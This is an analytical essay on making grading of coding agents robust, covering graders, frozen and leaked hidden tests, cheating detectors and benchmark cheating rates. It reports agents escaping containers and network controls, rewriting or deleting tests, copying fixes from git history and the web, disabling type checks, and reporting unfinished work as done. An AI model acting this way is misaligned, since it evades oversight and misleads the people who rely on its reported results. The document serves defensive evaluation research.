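A list of permitted sites limits where an agent can connect but not what it does there. Ding and colleagues cite a report from DeepSeek's sandbox team that agents retrieved code from GitHub through proxies meant for downloading packages. Houlamy and colleagues recount that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity evaluations got around network controls by exploiting vulnerabilities in a package mirror they were allowed to use.

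### The sudo L7 safeguards as a specification

*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) describes a grader that deliberately stays in the agent's container. The benchmark has 60 tasks written by senior engineers, with requests as vague as "make this faster". A language model grades each attempt against a hidden list of criteria. It reads the transcript, inspects and runs the code, and treats test results as evidence. Because the grader works on a machine the agent has used, it needs explicit safeguards against many of the risks that moving to a clean machine would remove. These safeguards therefore make a useful checklist, including for graders that do move.

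| Safeguard in sudo L7 | What it removes | Still needed with a clean grading container? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader can reach only the services that run their models | Looking up solutions during the task or the grading | Yes |
| The agent gets no repository history beyond the starting state, and the criteria arrive after it stops | Reading the fix or the criteria | Yes |
| The grader sees test output next to the agent's changes, inside tags that mark it as data | A doctored test suite that decides the score; output posing as instructions to the grader | Yes, if a model does the grading |
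| The system stops leftover processes before grading, after the checks and after the grader finishes | Background programs that alter files during grading | Yes, for processes that the candidate starts during the checks |
| The grader ignores instruction files and hooks left in the workspace | Hidden directions to the grading model | Yes, because a patch can contain them |
| The step that captures changes does not trust the repository's git configuration | Edits that the agent hides with ignore rules or hooks | Yes, because extracting a patch means reading the agent's repository |
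| The grade comes from the grader's own output, and a hash check confirms that its program is the released one | A forged grade file or a replaced grader | The first part, yes; the second matters less |
| The system flags altered system packages, an existing reward file or a starting commit dated after the container started | Nothing directly, but it exposes suspicious attempts | Mostly no |

The last safeguard only detects tampering. If an agent has altered a system package, the checks still run with the altered package, and someone has to decide what the flag means.

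A grader that reads the changes can notice a rewritten test or an obvious fake, which a grader that only compares values can't. But it can also make new kinds of mistakes. Heiner and colleagues studied three candidate grading models, and each agreed with an engineer on 85% or 86% of the individual criteria, about as often as a second engineer did.

### How far down independence has to go

Pinning an image moves trust from the grader to whoever built the image and to the tools they used, which were themselves built with other tools. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) is the classic argument that this regress has no comfortable end. It explains how to hide an attack in a compiler, the program that translates source code into something a machine can run.

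Thompson first changed the Unix C compiler so that it recognised the source of the login program and compiled in a second password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added another that made the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. After compiling this version once and installing it, he could delete both changes from the source. Compiling the clean source then still produced a corrupt compiler, which added the second password to the login program.

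Reading the source therefore can't establish that the program is safe. Thompson added that he could have attacked the assembler, the loader or the processor's microcode instead, and that attacks at lower levels are harder to detect. By the same reasoning, reading every line of a grader's tests and comparison code doesn't show whether the interpreter that runs them is safe.

Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gives the best-known reply, developing an idea that Henry Spencer posted in 1998. Let *A* be the suspect compiler, *s* its published source and *T* a second compiler with a different origin. Write c(*s*, *X*) for the program that results from compiling *s* with *X*. The check has three steps:

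1. Compile the source with the second compiler to get c(*s*, *T*). Its bytes will differ from those of *A*, because *T* generates code in its own way. But if *s* really is the source of *A*, the two programs should behave the same.
2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source again, which gives c(*s*, c(*s*, *T*)).
3. Compare the result with *A*, bit for bit.

Two compilers that behave identically produce identical output from identical input, so the final result should match *A* exactly. The suspect compiler takes no part in producing that result. If *A* contains something that its source doesn't, the comparison fails. If they match, the source accurately describes the program and is worth reviewing again, though it may still contain an attack in plain sight.

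The second compiler only has to be free of hidden code that would affect this compilation in the same way as any hidden code in the suspect compiler. Wheeler suggests using a compiler by different developers, an older one, or one that runs on a different kind of machine, so that an attacker would have had to corrupt several unrelated products consistently. The method also requires deterministic compilation, and Wheeler treats uncontrolled variation as a defect because it hides other problems. He demonstrated the check on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger gcc as the second compiler.

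This doesn't end the regress either, but it suggests a practical stopping point. Independence has to extend to every component that the agent, or anyone working with it, could have influenced. An agent that fixes a SymPy bug today had no influence on the compiler in an image pinned last year, so it cannot use Thompson's attack. But the candidate can attack the operating system's kernel at run time. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel to act outside a container and gain full control of the host machine. SplitBench runs on ordinary containers and assumes that code cannot escape them. Houlamy and colleagues note that lightweight virtual machines could replace the containers without changing the rest of the design.

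Trusting a grader without further checks is less comfortable when AI agents build it. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the SplitBench conversions, and other instances of the model reviewed them. There is no sign of sabotage, but that review approved two conversions with serious errors, which only the later attack campaign exposed.

Wheeler's use of diversity also applies here, in a weaker form. A team can grade the same candidate with two separately built graders and investigate every disagreement. Houlamy and colleagues did this with 1,374 pairs of verdicts and found 18 disagreements. In five, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. In twelve, the agent had changed or added test files, which the original grader ran and SplitBench did not. The last involved a candidate whose behaviour depended on timing. But agreement between two pass-or-fail verdicts is much weaker evidence than a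 bit-for-bit match, because both graders apply the same tests and can be wrong together.

### What a clean machine costs

Software often fails outside the environment where it was built, including software built by AI agents. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had agents construct benchmark tasks from written specifications, each of which needed an environment, build scripts and test scripts. After each stage of construction, the system copied the agent's files into a fresh container and ran them again. Of the 198 tasks that the agents completed, 108 had at least one stage that initially failed this replay. Builds that relied on something left over in the agent's container caused 82 of the 170 failures, and test scripts that didn't work in the new environment caused 47.

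The agents repaired these failures before the system accepted the tasks, so 55% is the share that needed at least one correction. It doesn't measure how often patches are rejected, and setting up a whole environment offers many more chances to depend on leftover state than fixing a bug in a prepared repository does. But a patch can fail in the same way if an agent installs a package without declaring it, because the code then works for the agent and fails in the clean grader.

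Whether that is a false rejection depends on the task. A merge gate is right to refuse a change that works only on its author's machine. But if a benchmark gives the agent no way to declare a dependency, the agent is penalised for the benchmark's design. An easy remedy is to let the agent try its work in a fresh container, with only the visible tests, before it submits.

Some tasks can't be moved to a separate grading environment. According to Harbor, its separate sandbox receives only copied files, so it can't check a running program. Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of 202 tasks to SplitBench. They excluded 14 of the remaining 22 because the tasks were incompatible with separate grading. These tasks needed special privileges, a running service, files outside any directory the grader could sensibly copy, or a speed measurement. AI agents did the conversions, which took a median of just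 under two hours and about $10 each. First drafts were rarely good enough, and reviewers raised issues with 173 of the 180 tasks.

Environments also break by themselves. Some of the tasks that Bouzenia and Pradel packaged later became unusable because outside dependencies changed, for example when build files disappeared. In one collection of training tasks, *Train What You Deploy* counts 6.9% as invalid, mostly because the environment failed a test of its own starting state. The pipeline discards such attempts. Scoring them as zero would train the model on faults it didn't cause.

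### Offline grading and the reference solution's packages

A grader without network access can reject correct code because a package is missing. Ding and colleagues tried to measure how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro, whose first version has an offline grading option. They took patches that the official evaluation had accepted and ran each one three times in three set-ups. The baseline imitated the networked grader by supplying the packages it would have downloaded. The second set-up only switched the network off. The third was also offline but supplied the packages each patch needed.

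The offline option rejected none of the 281 patches that qualified for the analysis. For 222 of them, in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, the three set-ups were identical, so those patches couldn't have revealed a problem. The evidence therefore comes from the other 59 patches, which are in Go and come from 25 tasks.

Zero rejections among 59 is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the true rejection rate is *r* and the patches are independent, the chance of seeing no rejection is (1 − *r*)^59. The upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

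*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/59) ≈ 4.95%

The rejection rate could therefore still be 3%, the threshold the team had set in advance. Ruling that out would take 99 independent patches without a rejection. Patches for the same task probably aren't independent, and the same calculation with 25 tasks gives an upper limit of 11.29% on the share of tasks with a rejection. The study excluded another 13 Go patches because they or their tasks failed its checks, and some of these patches may have been sensitive to the missing network. A follow-up on 63 more Go tasks was inconclusive because the reference solution for one of them crashed in a control run.

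Sometimes the offline option fails the reference solution too. This is easy to notice, and the obvious fix is to give the grader a cache of the packages that the reference solution needs. Ding and colleagues reconstructed such a cache from the published tooling of Lego-RL, a training system for coding agents. They deliberately chose 11 tasks whose reference solution changes the version of a Go package. The reference solution failed on 8 of them when the network was simply switched off, but passed on all 11 with the cache.

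The grader now works by the usual standard. But the team also had 15 accepted patches by AI models for seven of these tasks, and the grader rejected six of them in all three runs when it used the cache. On one task, from the project Flipt, three models had each added a version of the `semver` package that was not in the reference solution's dependency records, so the offline grader couldn't obtain it. All six patches passed every run once the grader had the packages they needed.

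Checking the reference solution can't reveal this fault, because the cache is built to contain everything that solution needs. The six rejections out of 15 show that the fault affects real patches from several models, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is, since Ding and colleagues picked the tasks where they expected it. In a training run, the error would systematically reward solutions that happen to use the same packages as the human developer and penalise equally good ones that don't.

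The solution is to supply each candidate's own dependencies after submission. A trusted machine reads which packages the candidate declares, downloads them, verifies their checksums and places them in the offline container. It leaves out later releases of the project being repaired, because they might contain the fix. This recovered all six patches.

The repair is less certain to keep bad patches out. The team had ruled that no patch rejected in the other two set-ups may pass in this one, and the Python patch that passed one run in nine broke that rule. The grader had supplied no extra packages, so the repair probably did not cause this, but it still counts as a failure under the rule. The repair also gives the candidate some control over what the grader installs, which pinning was supposed to prevent. That seems acceptable if the packages stay on the candidate's side of the inner boundary,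 but it is riskier if they share a process with the test runner and the comparison.

A grader therefore needs to be tested on more than a reference solution that should pass and an empty patch that should fail. Houlamy and colleagues add plausible wrong implementations and attacks tailored to the task. Ghosh releases a grader only if honest solutions score 1 and every scripted cheat scores 0. His published tasks include 40 distinct cheats. The Go results are a reason to add correct solutions that differ from the reference. If a benchmark has published its accepted patches, replaying them takes computing time but no new labelling.

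Some extra strictness is usually worthwhile in a merge gate. In the earlier example, half of 10,000 candidates are defective. If independent grading cuts the compromise rate from 5% to zero but lowers the pass rate of sound candidates from 95% to 90%, the share of passes that are sound rises from 94.1% to 98.9%, and 250 more sound candidates are rejected. Developers can look at the log, see a missing package and resubmit. A training run has nobody to do that, so the model is trained on the 250 mistaken rejections.

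## Altered and leaked tests, and what freezing them achieves

Even an uncompromised grader gives a misleading pass if it runs the wrong tests or if the agent already knew the tests. A hidden test set is supposed to prevent this through integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the tests without authorisation, and secrecy, meaning that the agent has not read them. An agent that deletes a failing assertion violates integrity, even though it learns nothing new. Finding a copy of the hidden tests on the web is called test leakage, and it violates secrecy without changing any files.

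Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested the two protections separately. They altered coding tasks so that one test contradicted the task description, for example by changing a correct expected count from 2 to 3. An agent could pass only by violating the description. In one setting, the agent could read and edit the tests. In another, it could read them, but the grader reversed any edits before scoring. In a third, it couldn't see them.

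Reversing the edits worked well against models such as Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by rewriting tests, but it did not stop models from special-casing the test inputs or returning always-equal objects. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered the pass rate on the original, solvable tasks. Read-only access restored that rate. Preventing edits therefore hinders an honest agent very little, while hiding the tests deprives it of useful information.

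### Kinds of alteration

*The Verification Horizon* and *FrogNano* (Kim, Shi and colleagues, 2026) both classify the ways agents alter tests. FrogNano is a small coding model from Microsoft Research, and its makers audited its attempts at SWE-bench Verified for reward hacking. The table compares the two schemes. A fixture is data or set-up code that tests rely on.

| Alteration | Example | Category in *The Verification Horizon* | Category in FrogNano's detector |
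|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted or skipped test | Marking a failing test as "skip" or "expected to fail" | Test-oracle tampering | Skip inserted, or weakened test if the agent deletes assertions |
| Weakened assertion | Accepting any number where the test required 7 | Test-oracle tampering | Weakened test |
| Changed fixture or expected output | Replacing a stored correct output with what the broken code prints | Test-oracle tampering | No category of its own |
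| Changed test selection | A configuration line that leaves a folder of tests out of the run | Evaluation-harness tampering | Harness or environment tampering |

Kim and colleagues also record whether each alteration could have been effective or was merely present. The grader discards the agent's changes to every file in the hidden test patch and installs the hidden versions before it runs anything. If an agent deletes an assertion from one of those files, the edit can't change the verdict, so the detector records the attempt and marks it ineffective.

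An edit to an existing test file survives into grading if the hidden patch doesn't change that file. If the file contains a required regression test, weakening that test can hide that the candidate broke an existing feature. The detector therefore marks the edit as potentially effective, meaning only that it could plausibly have changed the reward.

The judges confirmed hacking attempts in roughly 2% to 3% of FrogNano's runs, mostly edits to files that the grader would overwrite. Kim and colleagues report that none of the attempts worked. This result depends on the grader as much as on the model, because a merge gate that runs the candidate's own copy of the tests would have accepted the same edits.

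### Freezing a test set

Frozen tests are a test set fixed at a recorded version, which the author of the candidate cannot change and which the grader restores before grading. Setting this up takes four steps:

1. Record the version. A maintainer chooses a commit (a saved state of the repository) and computes a hash of each test file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file's content does. The record has to cover fixtures, expected outputs, shared helper code, selection rules and the list of required tests, and it must sit where the agent can't edit it.
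2. Deny write access while the agent works. This prevents accidents and makes the rule clear, but an agent with administrator rights can undo it.
3. Restore the files at grading. The grader throws away the candidate's versions, copies in the recorded ones, removes any test files the candidate added, and checks the hashes. It also checks that every required test actually ran.
4. Review test changes separately. If a candidate comes with edits to tests, someone other than its author considers them as a proposal of their own. Accepted edits become part of a new recorded version.

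The third step, restoring the test files, provides most of the protection. A hash can reveal that a file has changed, but restoring the file removes the effect of the change whether or not anyone noticed it. The restoration must be complete. FrogNano's "unprotected" test files are the ones left exposed when a grader restores only the files in the hidden patch. Removing added files also matters, since most of the disagreements between SplitBench and the original graders came from test files that the agent had changed or added.

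New tests that an agent writes for its own fix are often useful, and a team can run them as extra evidence, but they shouldn't become required until someone has reviewed them. Each new recorded version of the test list also makes verdicts harder to compare with earlier ones, since a revised list can change the verdict on the same code.

None of this helps against bypasses that leave the tests intact, such as an early exit.

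### When the old tests have to change

Some tasks require behaviour that contradicts the existing tests. In one SymPy task, `Min()` and `Max()` raise an error when called with no arguments, and an old test checks for that error. The reference solution removes the error, so a grader that restored the old test and required it to pass would reject every correct fix.

SWE-bench avoids this problem through the way it builds its lists. A test that passes before the reference solution and fails after it goes on neither list, so the obsolete check is not required, and the hidden tests contain the new expectation. A merge gate for new work has no reference solution to consult. Someone has to decide which of the old tests the task has made obsolete:

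1. Run the candidate against the frozen old tests and list the failures. For a sound SymPy fix, these should be only the checks for the old error.
2. For each failure, check whether the task description calls for the old behaviour to end. If it doesn't, the failure is a regression and the test stays.
3. Write the replacement from the description, without copying whatever the candidate happens to return, and make it as specific as the old test.
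4. Run the replacement on the old code, where it should fail, and then on the candidate.

The third step is easy to get wrong. Kim and colleagues use this task to teach their judging model that some test edits are legitimate. Their example of a correct replacement is `assert Min() == -oo`, where `oo` is SymPy's symbol for infinity. The sign appears to be a mistake. SymPy follows the usual convention that the minimum of no numbers is plus infinity, because adding a number can then only lower it. A reviewer who trusted the example would approve a test that a correct fix fails.

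Their general rule is still sensible: an edit does not weaken a test if the reference solution satisfies the new assertion. An edit most clearly weakens a test when it removes an assertion or makes the test accept a strictly larger set of outputs. An edit is harder to judge when the new expected value is just as strict as the old one but matches a wrong implementation written in good faith. About five of their judgements were borderline in this way.

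An agent that believes a test is wrong also needs a permitted way to say so. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and flag a task for a human. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, this cut the cheating rates of OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 from 54% to 9% and from 49% to 12%, respectively. It reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

### Leaks through repository history and the web

A frozen test file can still be public. Most coding benchmarks come from open-source projects whose developers published the fix and its tests years ago. An agent may therefore be able to look up both without touching the recorded copy, and every hash will still match.

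Despite the reported rate of zero, the appendix to FrogNano's audit describes, for example, a Django task that it labels a confirmed effective case of reward hacking. The submitted patch changes no test files. It follows the reference solution almost line for line, and the detector's first stage had flagged the run for possible leaks through the network and the repository's history.

The history leaks because git, the usual version-control system, keeps later commits when a project's files are set back to an old one, and a command such as `git log --all` lists them. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a case at their company, Poolside. Over one weekend, the SWE-bench Pro score of a model in training jumped by 20%, to about 64%, which would have put it at the top of the leaderboard. Other benchmarks showed no such jump. The model had been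 finding the reference solution in commits made after the snapshot.

Poolside removed those commits from the task images, and agents turned to GitHub. Blocking GitHub was awkward because the set-up and grading steps downloaded dependencies from it, and reading a dependency's source code there is a normal part of engineering. With GitHub blocked, agents searched web archives, other code hosts and package registries. One tried to download an older release of the package it was supposed to repair, to see how a function had looked before recent changes. Adams and colleagues then added an instruction not to copy solutions from the internet or from elsewhere in the repository. In early tests, this reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it.

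In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measures the problem for Cursor, another company. An AI auditor read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting, without knowing which had passed. It concluded that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts. The model looked up the fix on the public web in 57% of all attempts and mined the repository's history in 9%. One agent found a mirror of the benchmark that displayed the hidden tests and the reference solution. Another obtained hidden test files and hard-coded the error message they required.

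Cursor then reran the benchmarks in a stricter environment. It replaced the repository's history with a single commit until scoring and blocked network access except to a list of package registries. The table gives pass rates as percentages.

| Model | SWE-bench Pro, standard | SWE-bench Pro, strict | SWE-bench Multilingual, standard | SWE-bench Multilingual, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1 | 73.0 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
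| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's model) | 74.7 | 54.0 | 79.2 | 71.6 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | not given | not given | 77.8 | 74.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | fell by less than 1 point | | 76.3 | 76.1 |

On SWE-bench Multilingual, Opus 4.8 leads Opus 4.6 by almost 15 points in the standard environment and by 6 in the strict one, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two versions disappears. Composer also drops from above GPT-5.5 to below it.

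If 63% of Opus 4.8's successes on SWE-bench Pro were retrievals, as the auditor found, they account for about 55 points of its score, yet the score fell by only 14. Taken at face value, these figures mean the model could still pass about three quarters of the tasks for which it had looked up the answer. That estimate may be too high, because the strict environment allows package registries, and Poolside's agents tried to use them to retrieve answers. It could also be too low if blocking the network hampered some honest work.

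Both companies sell coding agents, and Jain recommends benchmarks built from private code, such as the one Cursor has. But both report unflattering results about their own models, and Cursor's model, Composer, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in Cursor's study. The size of the effect Cursor found calls for some caution, because Jain gives no error rate for the auditor and notes that the gaps depend on the prompt. Cursor's copies of the SWE-bench images also predated a fix that removed future commits.

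The Qwen Team's training data, published in *The Verification Horizon*, are consistent with this. The team had removed later commits from the repositories and cut network access for tasks that didn't need it. In that environment, attempts that tampered with tests passed 47% of the time and those that retrieved a solution passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if hardening had removed most of the advantage of editing tests and left the advantage of finding the answer.

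Removing the whole history also has a drawback. Developers often read old commits to find when a bug appeared, which Kim and colleagues rightly treat as normal debugging. Deleting only the commits made after the snapshot keeps the older ones available. Sealing the environment doesn't stop agents from looking for the answer. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that they looked even where no answer could leak.

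Leaked hidden tests are more dangerous than a leaked reference solution, because an agent can write code that fits the tests and nothing else, whereas a copied solution is at least sound code. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) warns that even refining code against the real hidden tests can break other functionality.

### Three ways to detect the damage

A team can also look for evidence of cheating afterwards, in case prevention failed. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three detectors of cheating by coding agents on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agents were OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each agent worked in a folder that held the problem, a solution file, the test cases and the script that ran them, and the agent could edit all of these.

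The first detector used held-out tests. The team removed 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agents, and flagged any solution that passed the visible cases but failed a held-out one. The second detector flagged any editing or deletion of the test files. The third was a language model that read the problem and the final solution and judged whether the solution was a hack.

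| Detector | What it flagged | Mistakes and misses |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 14 solutions: 7 hacks, 3 heuristics that didn't solve the general problem, 4 honest attempts | The 4 honest attempts were too slow or missed an edge case; 3 of Claude's heuristics passed every test |
| Test-file edits | 6 Gemini runs: 1 edit, 5 deletions | All 6 had submitted correct code; this method can't see hard-coded answers |
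| GPT-5 as judge | Most of the 12 confirmed hacks among 308 Codex and Claude solutions | 3 false alarms and 2 misses |

The file-edit detector did surprisingly badly. In the five deletions, Gemini solved the problem, ran the tests and then removed them, apparently to tidy up. Restoring the tests before grading makes such deletions harmless, so a team that freezes its tests needs this detector only to study what agents try to do.

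Held-out tests take little effort to add, and on the problems with fair tests, no outright hack that produced wrong code passed all of them. But they came from the same pool as the visible tests and had the same gaps. In three cases, the tests were so poorly spread that a heuristic passed both sets.

The judge did best, but the comparison somewhat favours it because Gabor and colleagues hand-checked mainly the solutions that some detector had flagged. A hack that no detector flagged would not count as a miss. Twelve hacks are also too few to rank the better judging models. Larger changes are harder to judge than short contest solutions. The monitors that Zhong and colleagues tested caught 86% to 89% of cheating on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks.

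Both of the judge's misses involved a faulty test. The judge couldn't see the test cases, so code written to match a wrong expected answer looked like an honest mistake. Faulty tests also seem to encourage hacking. On nine problems whose tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules, the three agents hard-coded answers 22% to 44% of the time, compared with 0% to 2% on the other 145. The gap is large, although nine problems give only a rough estimate.

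### How verdicts wear out a hidden test set

A hidden test set can leak even if nobody reads it, because each verdict reveals something about it. Suppose a program would normally pass, but its author makes it fail whenever a test input contains a negative number. The verdict then shows whether the hidden tests include one. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit of information, so *k* verdicts carry at most *k* bits.

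Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how such answers weaken a test. Their subject is statistics, where analysts check their findings on held-out data, but the argument carries over. Suppose a defective program chosen in advance has probability *β* of passing the hidden tests. If an agent sees *k* verdicts before writing its final candidate, those verdicts can come out in at most 2^*k* ways, and the agent might submit a different program in each case. Adding up the probabilities gives

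P(a defective final candidate passes) ≤ 2^*k* × *β*

If 100 hidden inputs are drawn at random and each defective program is wrong on 10% of all inputs, *β* is 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000. The bound is 2.7% after 10 verdicts and 87% after 15. After 16 it exceeds one and gives no guarantee. Keeping the bound fixed requires about 6.6 more hidden inputs for each additional verdict.

This is a worst case, and an ordinary gate for a single task does much better. If the agent stops at its first pass, every earlier verdict was a fail, so only one history of verdicts is possible before each submission. The chance that any of *k* defective candidates passes is then at most *k* × *β*, which is 2.7% after 1,000 submissions. Retries therefore raise the risk slowly if *β* is small.

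A test set becomes less useful as a check more quickly when the grader's replies contain more detail. If a grader reports the result of each of 52 tests, one submission can reveal up to 52 bits. If it names only the first failing test, there are 53 possible replies, including the one for passing every test, so a submission reveals at most about 5.7 bits. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes an online judge that gives this kind of feedback, reporting the number of the failing test case and a score out of 100.

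Wear also increases if submissions continue after a pass, as on leaderboards and in training. FrogNano's training used 256 attempts per update and 200 updates per round on about 300 tasks, or roughly 170 verdicts per task in each round, so those tests can't serve as an independent check on the model afterwards.

The theory assumes that the hidden tests are a random sample, but hand-written tests are not. The median SWE-bench task has one test for the reported bug, and *β* may be substantial for a plausible wrong fix. If so, the bound offers no protection to begin with.

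### Limiting what the verdicts reveal

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, study the problem on leaderboards for machine-learning competitions. Participants submit predicted labels for a public set of examples, and the organiser scores them against secret correct labels. The paper describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no labels.
2. Keep those that score at least 50%. By chance, each agrees with the secret labels slightly more often than not.
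3. For each example, submit the majority vote of the sets that remain.

The small chance agreements add up. With *k* submissions and *n* secret labels, the final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(*k*/*n*), while accuracy on new examples stays at 50%.

Their remedy, the Ladder, withholds most of the scores. The organiser compares each submission's score with the best so far. If the new score beats the old one by at least a fixed step, the organiser publishes it, rounded to a multiple of that step. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old best score, so the participant can't learn from small differences.

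The saving is large because a score can improve by a full step only a limited number of times. On a leaderboard with 4,000 secret labels, 1,000 exact scores could carry up to about 12,000 bits. With a step of 5 percentage points, Blum and Hardt's formula limits the Ladder's replies to about 360 bits. The worst-case error then grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. A second version of the Ladder needs no fixed step and publishes a score only if the improvement exceeds its estimated standard error.

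That idea would suit coding leaderboards. At a pass rate of 80% on 500 tasks, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.8 percentage points, so many published differences between models are probably too small to justify revealing information about the tests.

Dwork and colleagues demonstrated the risk of reusing held-out data with 10,000 variables that had no relation to the labels, so no method could do better than 50% on new data. An analyst who used the held-out data both to help choose 500 of the variables and to test the result measured an accuracy above 63%. Their reusable holdout algorithm, Thresholdout, prevents this by comparing the held-out result with the result on data the analyst can already see. If the two roughly match, it returns only the figure from the visible data. If they differ, it returns the held-out figure with random noise added and deducts one unit from a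 budget, and it stops returning results when the budget runs out.

A simpler version, SparseValidate, gives yes-or-no answers and limits how many may be "yes". For a coding gate, "yes" could mean that a candidate passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones. If at most two of 100 answers may be "yes", only 5,051 sequences of answers are possible, instead of 2^100. After the second "yes", the team would retire the hidden tests.

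People may exploit leaderboards less in practice than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition and found little overfitting and almost the same ranking with or without the Ladder. They suggest that people who use the score only to check whether they have beaten their previous best already behave as the Ladder would make them. AI agents can be pushed to exploit the score more. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) told Claude-based research agents to maximise their validation score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, that score was more than 10% better than the score on held-out data.

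Agents also make it easy to run many attempts in parallel, which weakens per-participant submission limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of test data the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant controls. A submission limit should therefore apply to all copies of an agent together.

Withholding feedback also hinders honest agents, which can use test failures to fix their code. In *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026), one open model passed 4 of 15 runs without hidden feedback, 8 with pass-or-fail verdicts and 10 with detailed feedback. Much of that gain may come from genuine repairs. On SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues found that allowing repeated submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the ordinary tasks from 80% to 83% and the cheating rate on the contradictory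 ones from 33% to 38%.

Failures at a merge gate can't stay secret for long, because a developer has to see what went wrong to fix it. A workable compromise is to show full logs for the visible tests and only pass or fail for the hidden ones. When someone has to disclose a hidden test to get a bug fixed, the team moves that test to the visible set and writes a new hidden one to replace it.

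## How often coding agents cheat their tests

The earlier calculations assumed a compromise rate *c* of 5% among defective candidates. Most studies of cheating measure something else. Some count attempts whether or not they worked, and many divide by all runs instead of only those that produced defective code. Converting such a figure into *c* takes three more numbers:

*c* = *q* × *h* × *w* / *d*

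Here *q* is the share of submissions that contain a cheating attempt, *h* is the share of cheating submissions whose code is defective, *w* is the share of defective cheating submissions that get past the gate, and *d* is the share of all submissions that are defective. *c* can be large even when *q* is small. Suppose an agent cheats in 4% of its submissions, only when it is stuck, and always gets past the gate. Then *c* is 8% if half of its submissions are defective, and 40% if one in ten is.

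### Gray Swan's tracker

The most recent comparison of models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched on 1 December 2026. One of its 17 benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times.

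| Model | Runs with cheating (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1 each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1 |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6 to 44.1 |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8 |

The low scores rest on very few cheating runs. With 25 scenarios run five times each, one cheating run would give a score of 0.8%. The actual number of runs must be somewhat different, because 4.1% isn't a multiple of 0.8%. Some scenarios presumably have several variants. Even so, one or two more cheating runs could double the leader's score. For Opus 5.5, the confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Noise may explain the order of the best few models, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for that.

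Gray Swan's definition of cheating also covers more than tests. It includes tampering with a scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent supposed to free up space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. Deleting the file was bad behaviour, but it wouldn't make a defective patch pass its tests. The score is therefore only a rough stand-in for *q* and gives no information about *w*.

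### Sessions with real users

Benchmark scenarios are artificial, and a model may recognise them. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) instead examined 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from coding agents at Transluce, the research organisation behind the study. Language models checked the transcripts for two kinds of misconduct. "Overselling" means leading the user to believe work is more complete or better tested than it is. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check or review without permission. A case counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production.

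In SWE-chat, the public dataset, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion. The rates in Transluce's sessions were 0.1% and 0.0%, so the study's headline figure of about 2% describes SWE-chat. Milder cases were much more common. Overselling of any severity occurred in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's.

Monitor evasion is more relevant to a test gate than overselling is. One agent wrote a loop that added a comment to the TypeScript files in two directories to switch off type checks. Overselling affects acceptance mainly when a team believes the agent's report and doesn't run the tests itself. But an agent can do both at once. An agent that had to convert a set of integration tests couldn't convert one of them, so it deleted that test and reported the conversion as done. Running the remaining tests would have shown no failure.

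Many sessions had no check to evade, so the rate among those that did must be higher than these percentages. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user had written explicit review rules that agents could break. Transluce labelled a case severe only if the transcript alone proved it. About four in five of the SWE-chat sessions used Claude Opus 4.6, an older model than the Claude models in Gray Swan's table.

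### When cheating decides the score

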